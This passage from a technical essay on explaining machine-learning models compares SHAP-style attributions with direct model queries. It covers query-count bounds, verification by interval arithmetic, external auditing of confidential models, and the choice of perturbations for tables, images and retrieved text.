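| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22 million | 59,049 |
| 20 | 210 million | 220 trillion | 3.5 billion |

For the corner case with ten features, the grid needs 380 times fewer queries than random sampling. With twenty features, neither is feasible for most users.

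### A limit for every method that only runs the model

Theorem D.2 by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that, for methods that learn about a model only by running it, no choice of queries avoids the rapid growth in the number needed as features are added. In the example, their bound implies at least 922 queries for ten features and about 944,000 for twenty.

Finding a change can take many queries because it could be in any of many small regions. Two cubes of width 0.02 fit side by side in a range of 0.05, so ten features give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ separate cubes. The output could rise to the noticeable height in a small pyramid inside any one cube and be flat everywhere else. A query reveals the pyramid only if it lands in that cube, so finding it with 90% probability, wherever it is, requires checking at least 90% of the cubes.

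Allowing pyramids to peak at the edges of the region makes the bound much tighter. Three peaks then fit along each feature, one at either end and one in the middle, and the number of hiding places rises to $N = 3^{10} = 59{,}049$. For any test that uses $n$ queries, including one that chooses each query in the light of earlier outputs,

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1 + \frac{n}{N} .$$

With no queries, this is the same limit as for guessing. Each query can raise the sum by at most 1/59,049, so 90% sensitivity with perfect specificity takes at least 53,145 queries. This calculation is also not in the paper. It means that in the worst case no method that only runs the model can reach those rates with 20,000 queries, and the grid of 59,049 points is nearly the best possible.

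Kernel SHAP and LIME also learn about a model only by running it, so this bound applies to them however they use the outputs, and would apply even if they were neither complete nor linear. Access to gradients doesn't help in the worst case either, because the model is flat outside its pyramid, so its gradient there is zero. Doing better requires assuming more about the model or inspecting its internal workings, as formal verification does.

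As $L$ grows, the pyramids in the bound can become narrower, so $N$ grows without limit and each query contributes less. If $L$ can be anything, no finite number of queries beats guessing in the worst case. A limit on steepness makes querying reliable, but it does not make SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores any more informative about whether the feature matters. Both methods fail even with $L = 1$, because the earlier one-feature model that scores zero despite rising inside the window never has a slope above 1. The contrast between querying and attributions therefore does not arise only because Theorem 3.3 allows models of any steepness while Theorem D.1 does not.

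### Where L comes from

Users rarely know $L$, and with ten features, a tenfold larger $L$ requires about ten billion times as many random queries. Computing $L$ exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as networks grow. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore studied simple bounds. Their lower bound is the steepest slope at any training example, and their upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its inputs.

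They could check these bounds on a small classifier with two features and three classes. The lower bound on $L$ was 136 and the upper bound 389, while sampling a million points across the input space gave 144. With $L = 144$ and the range and noticeable change from the earlier example, one feature would take about 830 random queries. Two features changed together would take about 380,000, rather than 18 if $L$ were 1. This network may be steeper than most, because its classes overlapped and it had to fit every training example correctly. Its steepest slopes were also near the boundaries between classes, and the guarantee only requires the limit to hold within the user's region.

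On larger networks the upper bound is useless. For ResNet50, an image classifier, Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the two bounds. They argue, with decent evidence, that the lower bound is much closer to how the network behaves on realistic inputs. When they mixed the ImageNet photographs at which the network's slopes were steepest, the slopes at the mixtures were less than twice as large as those at the original photographs.

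A user could follow their example by measuring slopes at points in her region and adding a safety margin. This seems a sensible way to choose $n$, but it does not guarantee the result, because the measurements can miss the same narrow steep areas that the queries would miss. Her estimate of $L$ would then be too low in the same cases where the queries fail.

Developers could instead build a limit into the model. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) does this for a language model with 145 million parameters by restricting its weights during training. With a guaranteed limit of 10, the model predicted 21.2% of held-out tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the best fast-training run at the time. Matching ordinary performance raised the guaranteed limit to $10^{264}$. The true value for that model is probably far smaller, but the guarantee is too loose to help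 choose a number of queries.

Some models have no finite $L$. The output of a decision tree or of boosted trees jumps whenever a feature crosses a split point. The same is true of any model if the bank reveals only "accept" or "refuse" instead of the score. Theorem D.1 does not cover these cases. One can still query such a model, but needs a different kind of guarantee.

### Asking how often instead of whether

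In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider a company that keeps its model confidential but returns the model's decision on each input an outside auditor sends. To find out whether postcode matters, the auditor sends pairs of applications that are identical except for postcode and checks whether the two decisions ever differ.

The guarantee concerns the share of all such pairs for which the decisions differ. If the share is zero, the auditor must always report that the feature has no effect. If it exceeds a tolerance, she must detect the effect with high probability. The guarantee doesn't cover shares between zero and the tolerance. Testing random pairs is enough to meet it, because if the decisions differ for a share $\epsilon$ of all pairs, they agree on all $n$ sampled pairs with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With a tolerance of 1% and a detection probability of 90%, the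 auditor needs 230 pairs.

That number is the same whether the application has three features or three thousand, and it requires no limit on steepness. But the auditor gives up on detecting rare effects. In the ten-feature example above, the detectable cube fills only about 0.01% of the region even when it is away from the edges, and 230 queries would find it about 2% of the time. An auditor checking whether a lender relies on postcode may accept missing an effect that changes one decision in ten thousand, but an engineer looking for a rare, dangerous response from a medical device may not.

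The averaged form of recourse that Bilodeau and colleagues use also avoids the explosion, because the error of an estimated mean shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, however many features there are. For the cubic $f(t) = t - 4t^3$ at $t = 0$ and a radius of 0.5, ten random increases and ten random decreases almost always give the right direction. At a radius of 0.7, where increases and decreases give nearly equal average outputs, 20 queries split the same way give the wrong direction about 44% of the time. Following the wrong advice then makes little difference to the applicant on average, but she should still hear that the answer is uncertain.

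An explanation can sometimes replace most of the queries. Yadav and colleagues show that if the model is a linear classifier and the company explains a decision by returning the nearest input that gets the opposite decision, one query is enough to tell whether a feature matters. The difference between the two inputs is parallel to the classifier's weights, so its entry for an unused feature is zero. The auditor has to know that the classifier is linear, and the company has to compute the nearest input and report it truthfully.

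### What SHAP costs by comparison

Computing attributions also requires querying the model, often more times than people realise. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues ran SHAP with 100 baseline samples and 500 sampled subsets of features. Combining every subset with every baseline sample takes 50,000 model evaluations for one input. They used 20 evaluations per feature to find the correct answer to the recourse question.

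For a dataset with a dozen features, getting the correct answers by querying the model directly took 240 evaluations, or 20 per feature. The SHAP scores took 50,000, about 200 times as many. Those 50,000 cover all the features at once, so SHAP would need fewer evaluations than direct queries if there were more than 2,500 features. A loan application has far fewer. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and asking about each one separately would take 61,440 evaluations, although people rarely ask about a single pixel. For networks, the plain gradient takes much less computation than either method, since one backward pass gives the slopes for every feature.

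Even for the difficult question about ten features changing together, the user could take the 50,000 evaluations allotted to SHAP and query the model directly at a random 85% of the grid's 59,049 points. She would then detect any noticeable change in the example with at least 85% probability and never raise a false alarm.

The experiments took their correct answers from querying the model, so a user who made the same queries would be right by construction. The figures therefore aren't a fair comparison between querying and SHAP. They show that attributions do poorly, but not how well a user would do with two or five queries per feature instead of 20. A proper test would compare the answers from so few queries with those from a much denser set of evaluations.

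The circularity is less of a problem here than in most experiments. The model's outputs define both end-tasks, so they are the natural evidence. The main risk, which more queries do not fix, is that the formal question differs from the user's, for instance because some of the changed inputs could never occur.

Querying the model also requires access to it, which the refused applicant usually lacks, and the bank has reasons to limit queries. Yadav and colleagues note that an auditor can learn a whole linear classifier with a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of features, so allowing many queries could reveal a confidential model. The bank could run the queries itself and send the applicant the results, perhaps as a table of payments and scores. She would then have to trust the bank to report them honestly, as she already does with an attribution.

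### Losing the summary

Unlike the values in a complete attribution, the results of separate queries don't add up to the applicant's gap from the average. Under the bank's original model, resetting her features to average one at a time gives −3 for debt and +2 each for income and savings, the same values that LIME gives with a very small $\sigma$. These add up to +1, while the actual gap is −1, because the two points that need both income and savings are counted twice.

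SHAP avoids the double counting by splitting those points equally. This helps when someone needs to divide a total, but the model does not determine how to split points that depend on two features jointly. For most decisions the three separate answers are at least as useful. They show that only one of the three resets, the one to average debt, would have turned the refusal into a loan.

One can rebuild a kind of summary by varying each feature in turn and listing the largest change each produces. With three values per feature, twenty features take 60 queries. But the list can miss features that matter only together. Suppose an applicant's income and savings are both 1. She gains two points for each step by which she raises both, but nothing if she raises only one. Checking every pair of the twenty features on a three-by-three grid would take 1,710 queries and could still miss effects that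 need three or more features.

### Questions nobody asked

Querying the model also requires suspecting a particular problem first. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, it relies on a hospital tag printed on the images. If she thought of the tag, she could remove it and run the network again. The hope is that attributions would draw her attention to it.

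To test this hope, Adebayo and colleagues added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They then confirmed which networks relied on the signal by querying them directly, adding the signal to new images and counting how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of predictions switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

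When the tag was present, the attributions usually highlighted it, even if the network ignored it. For the dog photographs, the attributions from a normal network had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 with a map that marked only the tag, on a scale where two unrelated images score close to zero. An engineer who trusted these heatmaps would have rejected a sound network. Running the network a few times with and without the tag would have shown that it ignored the tag.

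The case of the unknown signal is harder to judge. Here the engineer sees only images without the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks on such images. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak by their own rule of thumb. The heatmaps therefore differed, but this would not help an engineer who has only one network and does not know what a normal heatmap looks like. Two normal networks might also differ by this much.

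Their study with 200 participants is more direct evidence. People rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations. Half the groups received no warning about spurious signals. Among these, people who saw SmoothGrad gave the spurious network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only its predictions. SmoothGrad made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Even with a warning, only participants who saw scores for named concepts, a different kind of explanation, rated it below 3.

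*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown spurious correlations. It too evaluates explainers by comparing spurious networks with clean ones, so it measures whether the explanations contain the information, not whether an engineer with a single network would notice it.

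## Needing fewer queries, and what that assumes

In the previous section's example, the user needed 59,049 queries to find out for certain whether ten features could together change the output noticeably. Each feature had a range of 0.05, a noticeable change was anything above 0.01, and the output changed no faster than the features did ($L = 1$). The change could have been in any of 59,049 places, so the user had to check them all. Methods that need fewer queries rule out most of those places in advance, either by narrowing the question or by assuming something about the model.

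### Moving features one at a time or together

The user can check each feature separately with three queries, or 30 for all ten. If the features are the pixels of a watermark, she can instead treat them as one feature and brighten them all by the same amount. $L$ then limits how the model can respond to this shared change, just as it does for a single feature, so three queries are enough.

Both answers are certain, but only for the changes she allowed. Suppose the network responds to half the difference in average brightness between the left five pixels and the right five. Brightening the whole watermark evenly doesn't change this difference, so all three outputs would be the same. But brightening the left half by 0.025 and darkening the right half by the same amount would change the output by 0.025. This matters if she wants to know whether the network uses the watermark at all, but not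 if she wants to know what happens when the watermark fades evenly.

### Following the gradient

Knowing how fast the slopes can change is a powerful shortcut. Let $s$ be the gradient at the input $x$, and suppose the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of straight-line distance. For every point $z$ in the region,

$$|f(z) - f(x)| \le \sum_j |s_j|\,|z_j - x_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\,\lVert z - x\rVert^2 .$$

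If the input is in the middle of the region, no feature moves by more than 0.025, so the squared distance is at most $10 \times 0.025^2 = 0.00625$. With $\beta = 1$ and a gradient of zero, the output changes by at most about 0.0031 anywhere in the region. One gradient is therefore enough to answer the question that took 59,049 queries. This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound, because the slope jumps at the edges of the pyramids in its proof, so no finite $\beta$ holds for them.

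ReLU networks generally have such edges too. The unit $\max(0, t - 0.01)$ has a gradient of zero at $t = 0$ but starts to rise at $t = 0.01$. Even for a smooth network, this argument holds in the example only if $\beta$ is at most 3.2.

Without a known $\beta$, people can still use gradients to search. They take a small step in the direction that raises the output fastest, compute the gradient again, and repeat until nothing improves. If the output is concave over the region, meaning it never dips below a straight line between two points on its graph, small enough steps lead to the highest value. The bank's jagged debt term isn't concave. A search that starts at the applicant's present debt and considers only repayments stops immediately, because every small payment lowers her score. Someone relying on that search would conclude that no payment helps, although paying off 1.14 steps would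 get her the loan.

Starting from several random debts between 0 and 2 solves this, since any start below 1.5 leads down to zero debt. Five starts would all fail only about 0.1% of the time. In general, if a share $b$ of the starting points leads to the change, all $k$ starts miss it with probability $(1-b)^k$. But when the response is flat except for a narrow pyramid, the search does no better than random queries.

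If a search finds a point where the model's output changes, anyone can confirm the change by running the model on that point. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that a failed search does not prove that the output can't change. They also note that some explainers built on such searches run over 50,000 of them for one explanation.

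### Searching over masks

Several methods for images search over masks that blur or hide parts of the picture. Bilodeau and colleagues name some that earlier studies had found better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on many tasks:

- Fong and Vedaldi (2017) learn a blurring mask that changes the class probability while staying as informative as possible.
- RISE (2018) tries random masks to learn which ones change the output most.
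- XRAI (2019) uses masking to find the regions that most change the class probability.
- iGOS++ (2021) learns a mask by both removing parts of the image and adding them back.

None of these came with a theorem saying which end-tasks it answers reliably.

Masks reduce the number of possible inputs, but usually not enough to try them all. An image divided into 64 segments still has $2^{64}$ on-off combinations, more than $10^{19}$. Averaging over random masks takes far fewer queries.

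However, an average can hide a strong effect. Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of two segments is visible, and 0 otherwise. Both are visible in the original image, so hiding either one raises the output from 0 to 1. Under random masks that show each segment half the time, the average output is 0.5 whether a given segment is visible or hidden. A method that compares these averages would score both segments zero, but two queries that each hide one segment would reveal both effects.

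### Assuming that few features act together

Suppose the user knows that the ten features never interact, so the model is a sum of one-feature functions. Let $L_j$ be the steepest slope of feature $j$'s function. These slopes add up to at most $L = 1$, because all ten features could be at their steepest points at once. The user queries three evenly spaced values of each feature while keeping the others fixed. If no output changes, feature $j$ can change the output by at most $0.0084\,L_j$ between the queried values, so all ten together can change it by at most 0.0084, which is below 0.01. Thirty queries are therefore enough to rule out a noticeable change in the output from any combination of the features.

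If features can interact but at most two of the ten matter, 27 queries are enough, even if the user doesn't know which two. She labels each feature's three values 0, 1 and 2, and makes one query for each triple $(a, b, c)$ of these labels. In each query she sets every feature by a different rule, such as $a$, $b$, $a + b$ or $a + 2b + c$, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. There are 13 such rules with no two multiples of each other, and any two of them produce all nine pairs of values over the 27 queries, so the queries cover every combination of the two features that matter, whichever they are.

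These savings disappear if the assumption is slightly wrong. Suppose the model responds only when three features are all in the top third of their ranges, and the user has set them by the rules $a$, $b$ and $a + b$ modulo 3. When $a$ and $b$ are both 2, the third feature is 1, so none of the 27 queries puts all three in the top third. The output never changes, and the user wrongly concludes that the features don't matter. The 30 single-feature queries would miss this response too.

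Knowing that features don't interact also helps little if each feature's own function can be arbitrarily complicated. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for sums of one-feature decision trees of unlimited depth, even though these models contain no interactions.

### Opening the network and bounding its output

Someone who has the network's weights can prove a statement about every input in the region without sampling any of them. The simplest method passes intervals through the network:

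1. Write down the lowest and highest value of each feature.
2. For each hidden unit, compute the lowest and highest weighted sum. A positive weight takes the feature's low end for the minimum and its high end for the maximum, and a negative weight does the reverse.
3. Apply the unit's function, such as $\max(0, z)$, to both ends.
4. Repeat for each layer until the output.

The true output always lies within the final interval. Take the ReLU unit $\max(0, \bar{x} - 0.04)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of ten features that each range from 0 to 0.05. It is active only in a small corner of the input space, and finding such a unit with 90% probability takes 8,200 random queries, as calculated in the previous section. One pass of interval arithmetic gives an average between 0 and 0.05, and therefore an output between 0 and 0.01, which is the unit's exact output range.

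However, the bounds are often too wide. Suppose a network computes $\max(0, u + 1)$ in two separate units and subtracts one from the other, so the result is always zero. For $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, each unit's interval is [0.5, 1.5], and the method gives [−1, 1] for the difference because it ignores that both units depend on the same $u$. Tighter methods bound each unit above and below with straight lines and keep the dependence on $u$, which in this case gives exactly zero. According to Fel and colleagues, early exact methods struggled even with small networks, so newer ones use looser bounds to run faster.

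A bound on the output may also not show whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The rising and falling one-feature models from the section on the impossibility theorem both have outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 in the window. A bound on the slope would distinguish them. In the rising model, the unit with the steep negative slope stays inactive throughout the window, which proves that the slope is 1 everywhere inside it.

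Fel and colleagues use such bounds to build an explainer called EVA. For an image that the network assigns to class $c$, they compute an upper limit on how far any other class can overtake $c$ when the pixels move within a region $\mathcal{B}$:

$$\overline{AO}(\mathcal{B}) = \max_{c' \neq c}\; \overline{f}_{c'}(\mathcal{B}) - \underline{f}_{c}(\mathcal{B}).$$

The bars mark proven upper and lower bounds. If $\overline{AO}(\mathcal{B})$ is zero or less, no change within the region $\mathcal{B}$ can make another class score higher than $c$. EVA scores a group of pixels $u$ by fixing those pixels, recomputing the bound over the smaller region $\mathcal{B}_u$, and reporting the drop, $\overline{AO}(\mathcal{B}) - \overline{AO}(\mathcal{B}_u)$.

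The guarantee holds for each limit but not for the score, because the difference between two upper limits need not be close to the difference between the true values. A proof that the decision cannot change is therefore much more trustworthy than the heatmap built from the same bounds. Suppose another class's lead over $c$ is $v$ plus the pair of units that always cancel, and both $u$ and $v$ range from −0.5 to 0.5. With simple intervals, the upper limit on the lead is 1.5. Fixing $u$ at 0 lowers it to 0.5, and fixing $v$ at 0 lowers it to 1. So $u$ gets a score of 1 despite having no effect, while $v$ gets only 0.5 even though it alone determines the lead. Tighter bounds correct this example, so EVA's ranking depends on the verification method as well as on the network.

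### Explanations that save an auditor queries

An outside auditor usually can't see the weights, but the company might return an explanation with every decision. With a linear classifier and truthful nearest counterfactuals, one query can show whether a feature matters. Yadav and colleagues extend this to decision trees, where the explanation is the path of splits that led to the decision. The auditor queries an application and reads its path. If postcode appears on it, she stops and reports that the tree is sensitive to postcode. Otherwise she changes a feature on the path so that the next application takes a different branch, and continues. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were much lower. These are the results for trees with a depth limit of 15:

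| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Average queries using paths | Average queries using random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit Default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison probably makes the path method look better than it is. A tree can split on postcode and then make the same decision on both sides. Standard training programs often produce such splits because they make the two groups purer, even when both have the same majority. Postcode then appears on a path even though changing it may never change a decision. Yadav and colleagues treat any appearance as proof of sensitivity, which breaks their own requirement that the auditor never accuse a model whose decisions don't depend on the feature. The random-pair method counted only actual changes in the decision, which are harder to find. An auditor can fix this by using the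 path as a lead, changing only the postcode, and checking whether the decision changes.

Yadav and colleagues also study anchors, which are boxes around an input within which all or most points get the same decision. For linear classifiers, a correct anchor can be so badly placed that it gives no information beyond the decision itself, so anchors barely reduce the worst-case number of queries. With typical anchors, learning the Adult Income classifier to a given accuracy took less than half as many queries.

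### Explanations that describe a whole region

Günther and colleagues found that explanations covering a region can be informative even when the model is complicated. An anchor is informative for decision trees of any depth if every point in its box gets the same decision. A counterfactual is informative for the same trees, and for all continuous functions, if it is the nearest input with a different decision, because every closer input must then get the original decision. But most programs search only for some nearby input with a different decision, and finding one rules out almost nothing about a complicated model.

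By the same standard, an anchor that holds for 99% of its box is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because the exceptions could be at any finite set of points one checks. This seems too harsh, since an applicant drawn at random from the box would still have a 99% chance of getting the stated decision, which may be all that an auditor interested in frequencies wants to know.

Someone still has to check whether the regional claim is true. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024), an auditor receives a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations. Each explanation consists of a region and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations that fail, meaning that the rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen fraction of the applicants in its region.

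The number of applicants she needs depends mainly on $\lambda$, the share of the population in the smallest region. If that region contains one in every 10,000 applicants, a sample of 10,000 includes on average only one person from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that roughly $1/\lambda$ applicants are enough, apart from factors that depend on the required accuracy. They also prove that for any auditor, there is a model and explainer for which a sample much smaller than $1/\lambda$ gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. This lower bound assumes that $\lambda$ is small compared with the required accuracy and that, roughly speaking, at least one feature is continuous.

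With many features, accurate regions can be far smaller. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the middle sphere is in a different class from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule on a ball-shaped region either is wrong at least a sixth of the time or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one data point in a billion.

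Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. The theorem supports this for auditors who cannot choose which points they see. An auditor who can choose her queries can put them all inside the stated region. If the rule is wrong in more than 1% of that region, 230 random queries there would find an error with 90% probability. Neither kind of auditor can check SHAP scores this way, because the scores don't specify a region or a rule, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge.

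### If the company lies

Explanations save queries only if the auditor can trust them. Suppose a linear classifier gives income a weight of 1 and postcode, recorded as a number, a weight of 0.1. The nearest counterfactual changes both, but the company could return one that changes only income, which would still reverse the decision and be only 0.5% further away. An auditor relying on a single query would conclude that the model doesn't use postcode. To check the counterfactual, she could sample closer points and see whether any of them also reverse the decision, as Yadav and colleagues suggest, but only about one in 4,800 would.

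Checking anchors also takes many queries. By the bound in Yadav and colleagues' paper, about 15,000 samples are needed to estimate, to within one percentage point and at 90% confidence, what share of an anchor's box gets the stated decision. Without any explanations, 230 random pairs would be enough to detect a feature that changes 1% of decisions. Yadav and colleagues sensibly recommend ignoring the anchors if the company is likely to lie.

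A company could also change its model after the audit while keeping the answers it has already given. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) cites a result by Yan and Zhang that random sampling in this case needs on the order of $\log|\mathcal{H}|/\epsilon^2$ queries, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models the company might use and $\epsilon$ is the error the auditor accepts. For a million possible models and an error of 0.05, this is about 5,500 queries, times a constant factor. The auditor has to know $\mathcal{H}$, though, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the company can switch to a model outside it.

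### Testing the assumption itself

Each shortcut assumes something about the model, and its answer is only as reliable as that assumption. An auditor can test some assumptions by running the model. To test for interactions, she draws a random point in the region, adds up the output changes from moving each feature separately to its value at that point, and compares the total with the change from moving them all together. If the two differ, the features interact. With ten features, 230 such comparisons take about 2,500 queries and have a 90% chance of revealing any interaction that affects more than 1% of the region.

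A few queries cannot establish that a model has no interactions. A constant model has no interactions, but adding one small pyramid to it creates some. If a few queries were enough to rule out interactions, they would also be enough to distinguish these two models, which contradicts the exponential lower bound. The same argument applies to the assumption that only two features matter. The problem is even worse for an assumed limit on steepness, because the pyramid can be arbitrarily narrow. An auditor who can only run the model therefore can't use such assumptions to prove that an effect is absent, unless she gets them from another source.

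But she can prove that postcode has an effect, whatever kind of model the bank uses, by finding two applications that differ only in postcode and get different decisions. She can also put an upper limit on how often such effects occur among applications sampled by a stated method.

Proving that an effect is absent across a large region requires looking inside the model. An inspector with the model file can easily check many assumptions, for example by reading off the depth of a tree, seeing that a classifier is linear, or running a verification program on a network. If the bank wants to keep the model secret, Yadav and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could let the bank prove a property of its model without revealing the weights. The auditor would also have to make sure that the bank really uses this model, because queries alone could not reveal that the bank was answering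 from a different one. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the auditor's queries. She could then compare the model's answers with the decisions that real applicants received.

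## Which changed inputs to ask about, in tables, images and text

Suppose the bank adds the ratio of debt to income to its columns for income and debt. An applicant earns $40,000 and owes $20,000, so her ratio is 0.5. To see whether a raise would help her, the bank changes her income to $50,000, leaves the rest of the row alone and runs the model. But with that income her ratio would be 0.4, so no applicant could match the changed row.

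If the model's score is income in tens of thousands minus ten times the ratio, the applicant scores 4 − 5 = −1. The changed row, which keeps the old ratio, scores 5 − 5 = 0, while a real person with the higher income and the same debt would score 5 − 4 = 1. The bank ran the query correctly, but the result shows a gain of one point when the raise would give her two.

### Changing the row and changing the world

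To find out what a change in the world would do, rather than an edit to one column, the user must also change the other inputs it would affect. Here the user can work these out by arithmetic, but usually someone has to know or assume them. For example, if the applicant gets her raise by moving to a new employer, her years in the job fall to zero, and her score could go down.

Age needs different treatment, because it affects income and repayment separately, and a raise doesn't change it. In causal inference, age is called a confounder, while the ratio and the years in the job are mediators, which carry the effect of the change in income. A query about the world should let the mediators change and hold the confounders fixed. Replacing the applicant's row with that of a typical person who earns $50,000 would give a realistic input but the wrong comparison, since that person may well be older.

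| Question | What to change | Must the changed input be realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use this column at all? | The column alone | No |
| What happens if I earn more? | Income and everything that follows from it | Yes |
| How often does postcode alter decisions? | Postcode, in a sample of real applications | Yes, or the frequency means little |
| Could a doctored application fool the model? | Anything the system accepts | No |

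Two models can give the same output for every possible applicant but different outputs for unrealistic inputs. One model might subtract ten times the ratio column from its output, while another calculates the ratio from the debt and income columns and subtracts ten times that. They agree whenever the ratio column equals debt divided by income, but editing that column alone changes only the first model's output. An engineer who wants to drop the column needs to know this, but an applicant doesn't.

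The training data contain no impossible rows, so a complicated model's output on them may be largely an accident of training. If the output changes only on impossible rows, the bank has learned that the model uses the column, but not that the column has ever affected a decision. If the output stays constant on realistic rows, the model could still respond to the column on other rows.

### Pixels, patches and objects

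With photographs, the user first has to decide what counts as one feature. Changing one pixel usually shows little, because its neighbours carry nearly the same information. Patches need fewer queries than single pixels, but their edges cut through objects. Using whole objects as features fits the questions people tend to ask, such as whether a network's output depends on the ball, but someone has to outline the ball, and the outline may leave out its shadow.

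In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) examine a model that described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. They hid patches in many combinations and measured how likely the model was to produce the same description. The patches with the dog and those with the ball contributed more together than separately. Different patches of the dog contributed less together than separately, which suggests that each could partly stand in for the others. Hiding the whole dog at once would have left no part of it to make up for the loss. A small effect for one patch can therefore mean either that the patch is irrelevant or that neighbouring patches can stand in for it.

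Removing the ball also requires choosing what to put in its place. Suppose one network recognises basketballs by their orange colour and another by their black seams. Blurring the ball removes the seams but leaves an orange smudge, so only the second network's output falls. A grey disc removes both the colour and the seams but keeps the round outline, and the result may be unlike any training image. Using an image-generating model to fill the space with floor comes closest to testing what the network would output without the ball. But the generating model may add another ball because the dog is in a playing pose, so researchers should check the filled-in photographs before drawing conclusions from an unchanged output.

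Blurring is a good test of whether a model relies on fine detail, and filling in is a better test of whether it relies on an object's presence. Disagreement between the methods can also be informative, as it is for the orange and seam networks.

### Deleting, hiding and replacing text

Many systems answer questions by retrieving documents and passing them to a language model along with the question. The user may want to know which passage produced the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines context attribution as scoring each part of the supplied text for its contribution to the response. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from ordinary citation, which looks for text that supports an answer, whether or not that text caused the model to give it.

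Their method is close to LIME, but it uses sentences as the features and weights every combination of deletions equally. It makes 32 shortened versions of the text, deleting each sentence with probability one half. For each version, it computes the probability $p$ that the model would give its original response word for word. It then fits a linear model to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

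In one example, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much. The number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as the unit, the linear model predicted the effects of deletions less well, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

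On two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions as well as or better than scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning, and it did so with little computation. The tests didn't examine whether deletion is the right change to make.

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John. Replacing a word with a placeholder keeps the word's position. When Kang and colleagues do this to "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress", the predicted sentiment changes from positive to negative. But while some language models are trained with such placeholders throughout, others are hardly ever trained with them, which makes the placeholder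 itself an unusual input for those models.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows how much the choice of changed input can matter. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with three true but irrelevant ones, the model declined to answer any of the 147 questions, because it had been told to use only the supplied text. When they removed the passages, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, about six percentage points more than with the retrieved passages. The retrieved passages therefore look essential or slightly harmful, depending on whether they are replaced or removed. Part of the difference comes from the instructions, though, which had to change when there was no text to use.

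Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, use replacement to test whether an answer comes from the passages or from what the model learned in training. They take a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, change it everywhere in the passages and ask again. They count the answer as coming from the passages if it now contains the false value, and from memory if it still contains the original. On a set of 800 factual questions, the share from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

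These rates depend heavily on the size of the change:

| Change to the date | From memory, Qwen2.5-7B | From memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

This is probably because an absurd date makes a model less likely to follow the passage. If so, no single figure describes how often a model relies on memory. Small changes seem better here because they produce passages like those the model would normally receive. Even at the middle setting, in about a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B, the answer gave both the false date and the original one, along with an objection that the source looked wrong.

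Traces of the old value left in the input can also distort the result. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the bodies of the passages but not their titles, and fixing this roughly halved the measured rates.

### Rewriting to change one idea

Some questions are about an idea rather than a passage. A restaurant may want to know how much complaints about noise lower the rating a model predicts from a review. Deleting the sentence about noise would also delete anything else it mentions, so someone has to rewrite the review without the complaint.

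For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) hired people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, which produced 15,089 texts in all. Each edit targeted one of four topics: food, service, ambiance or noise. Five people checked each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. The effect of an edit on a model is the difference between the model's outputs on the two versions of the review.

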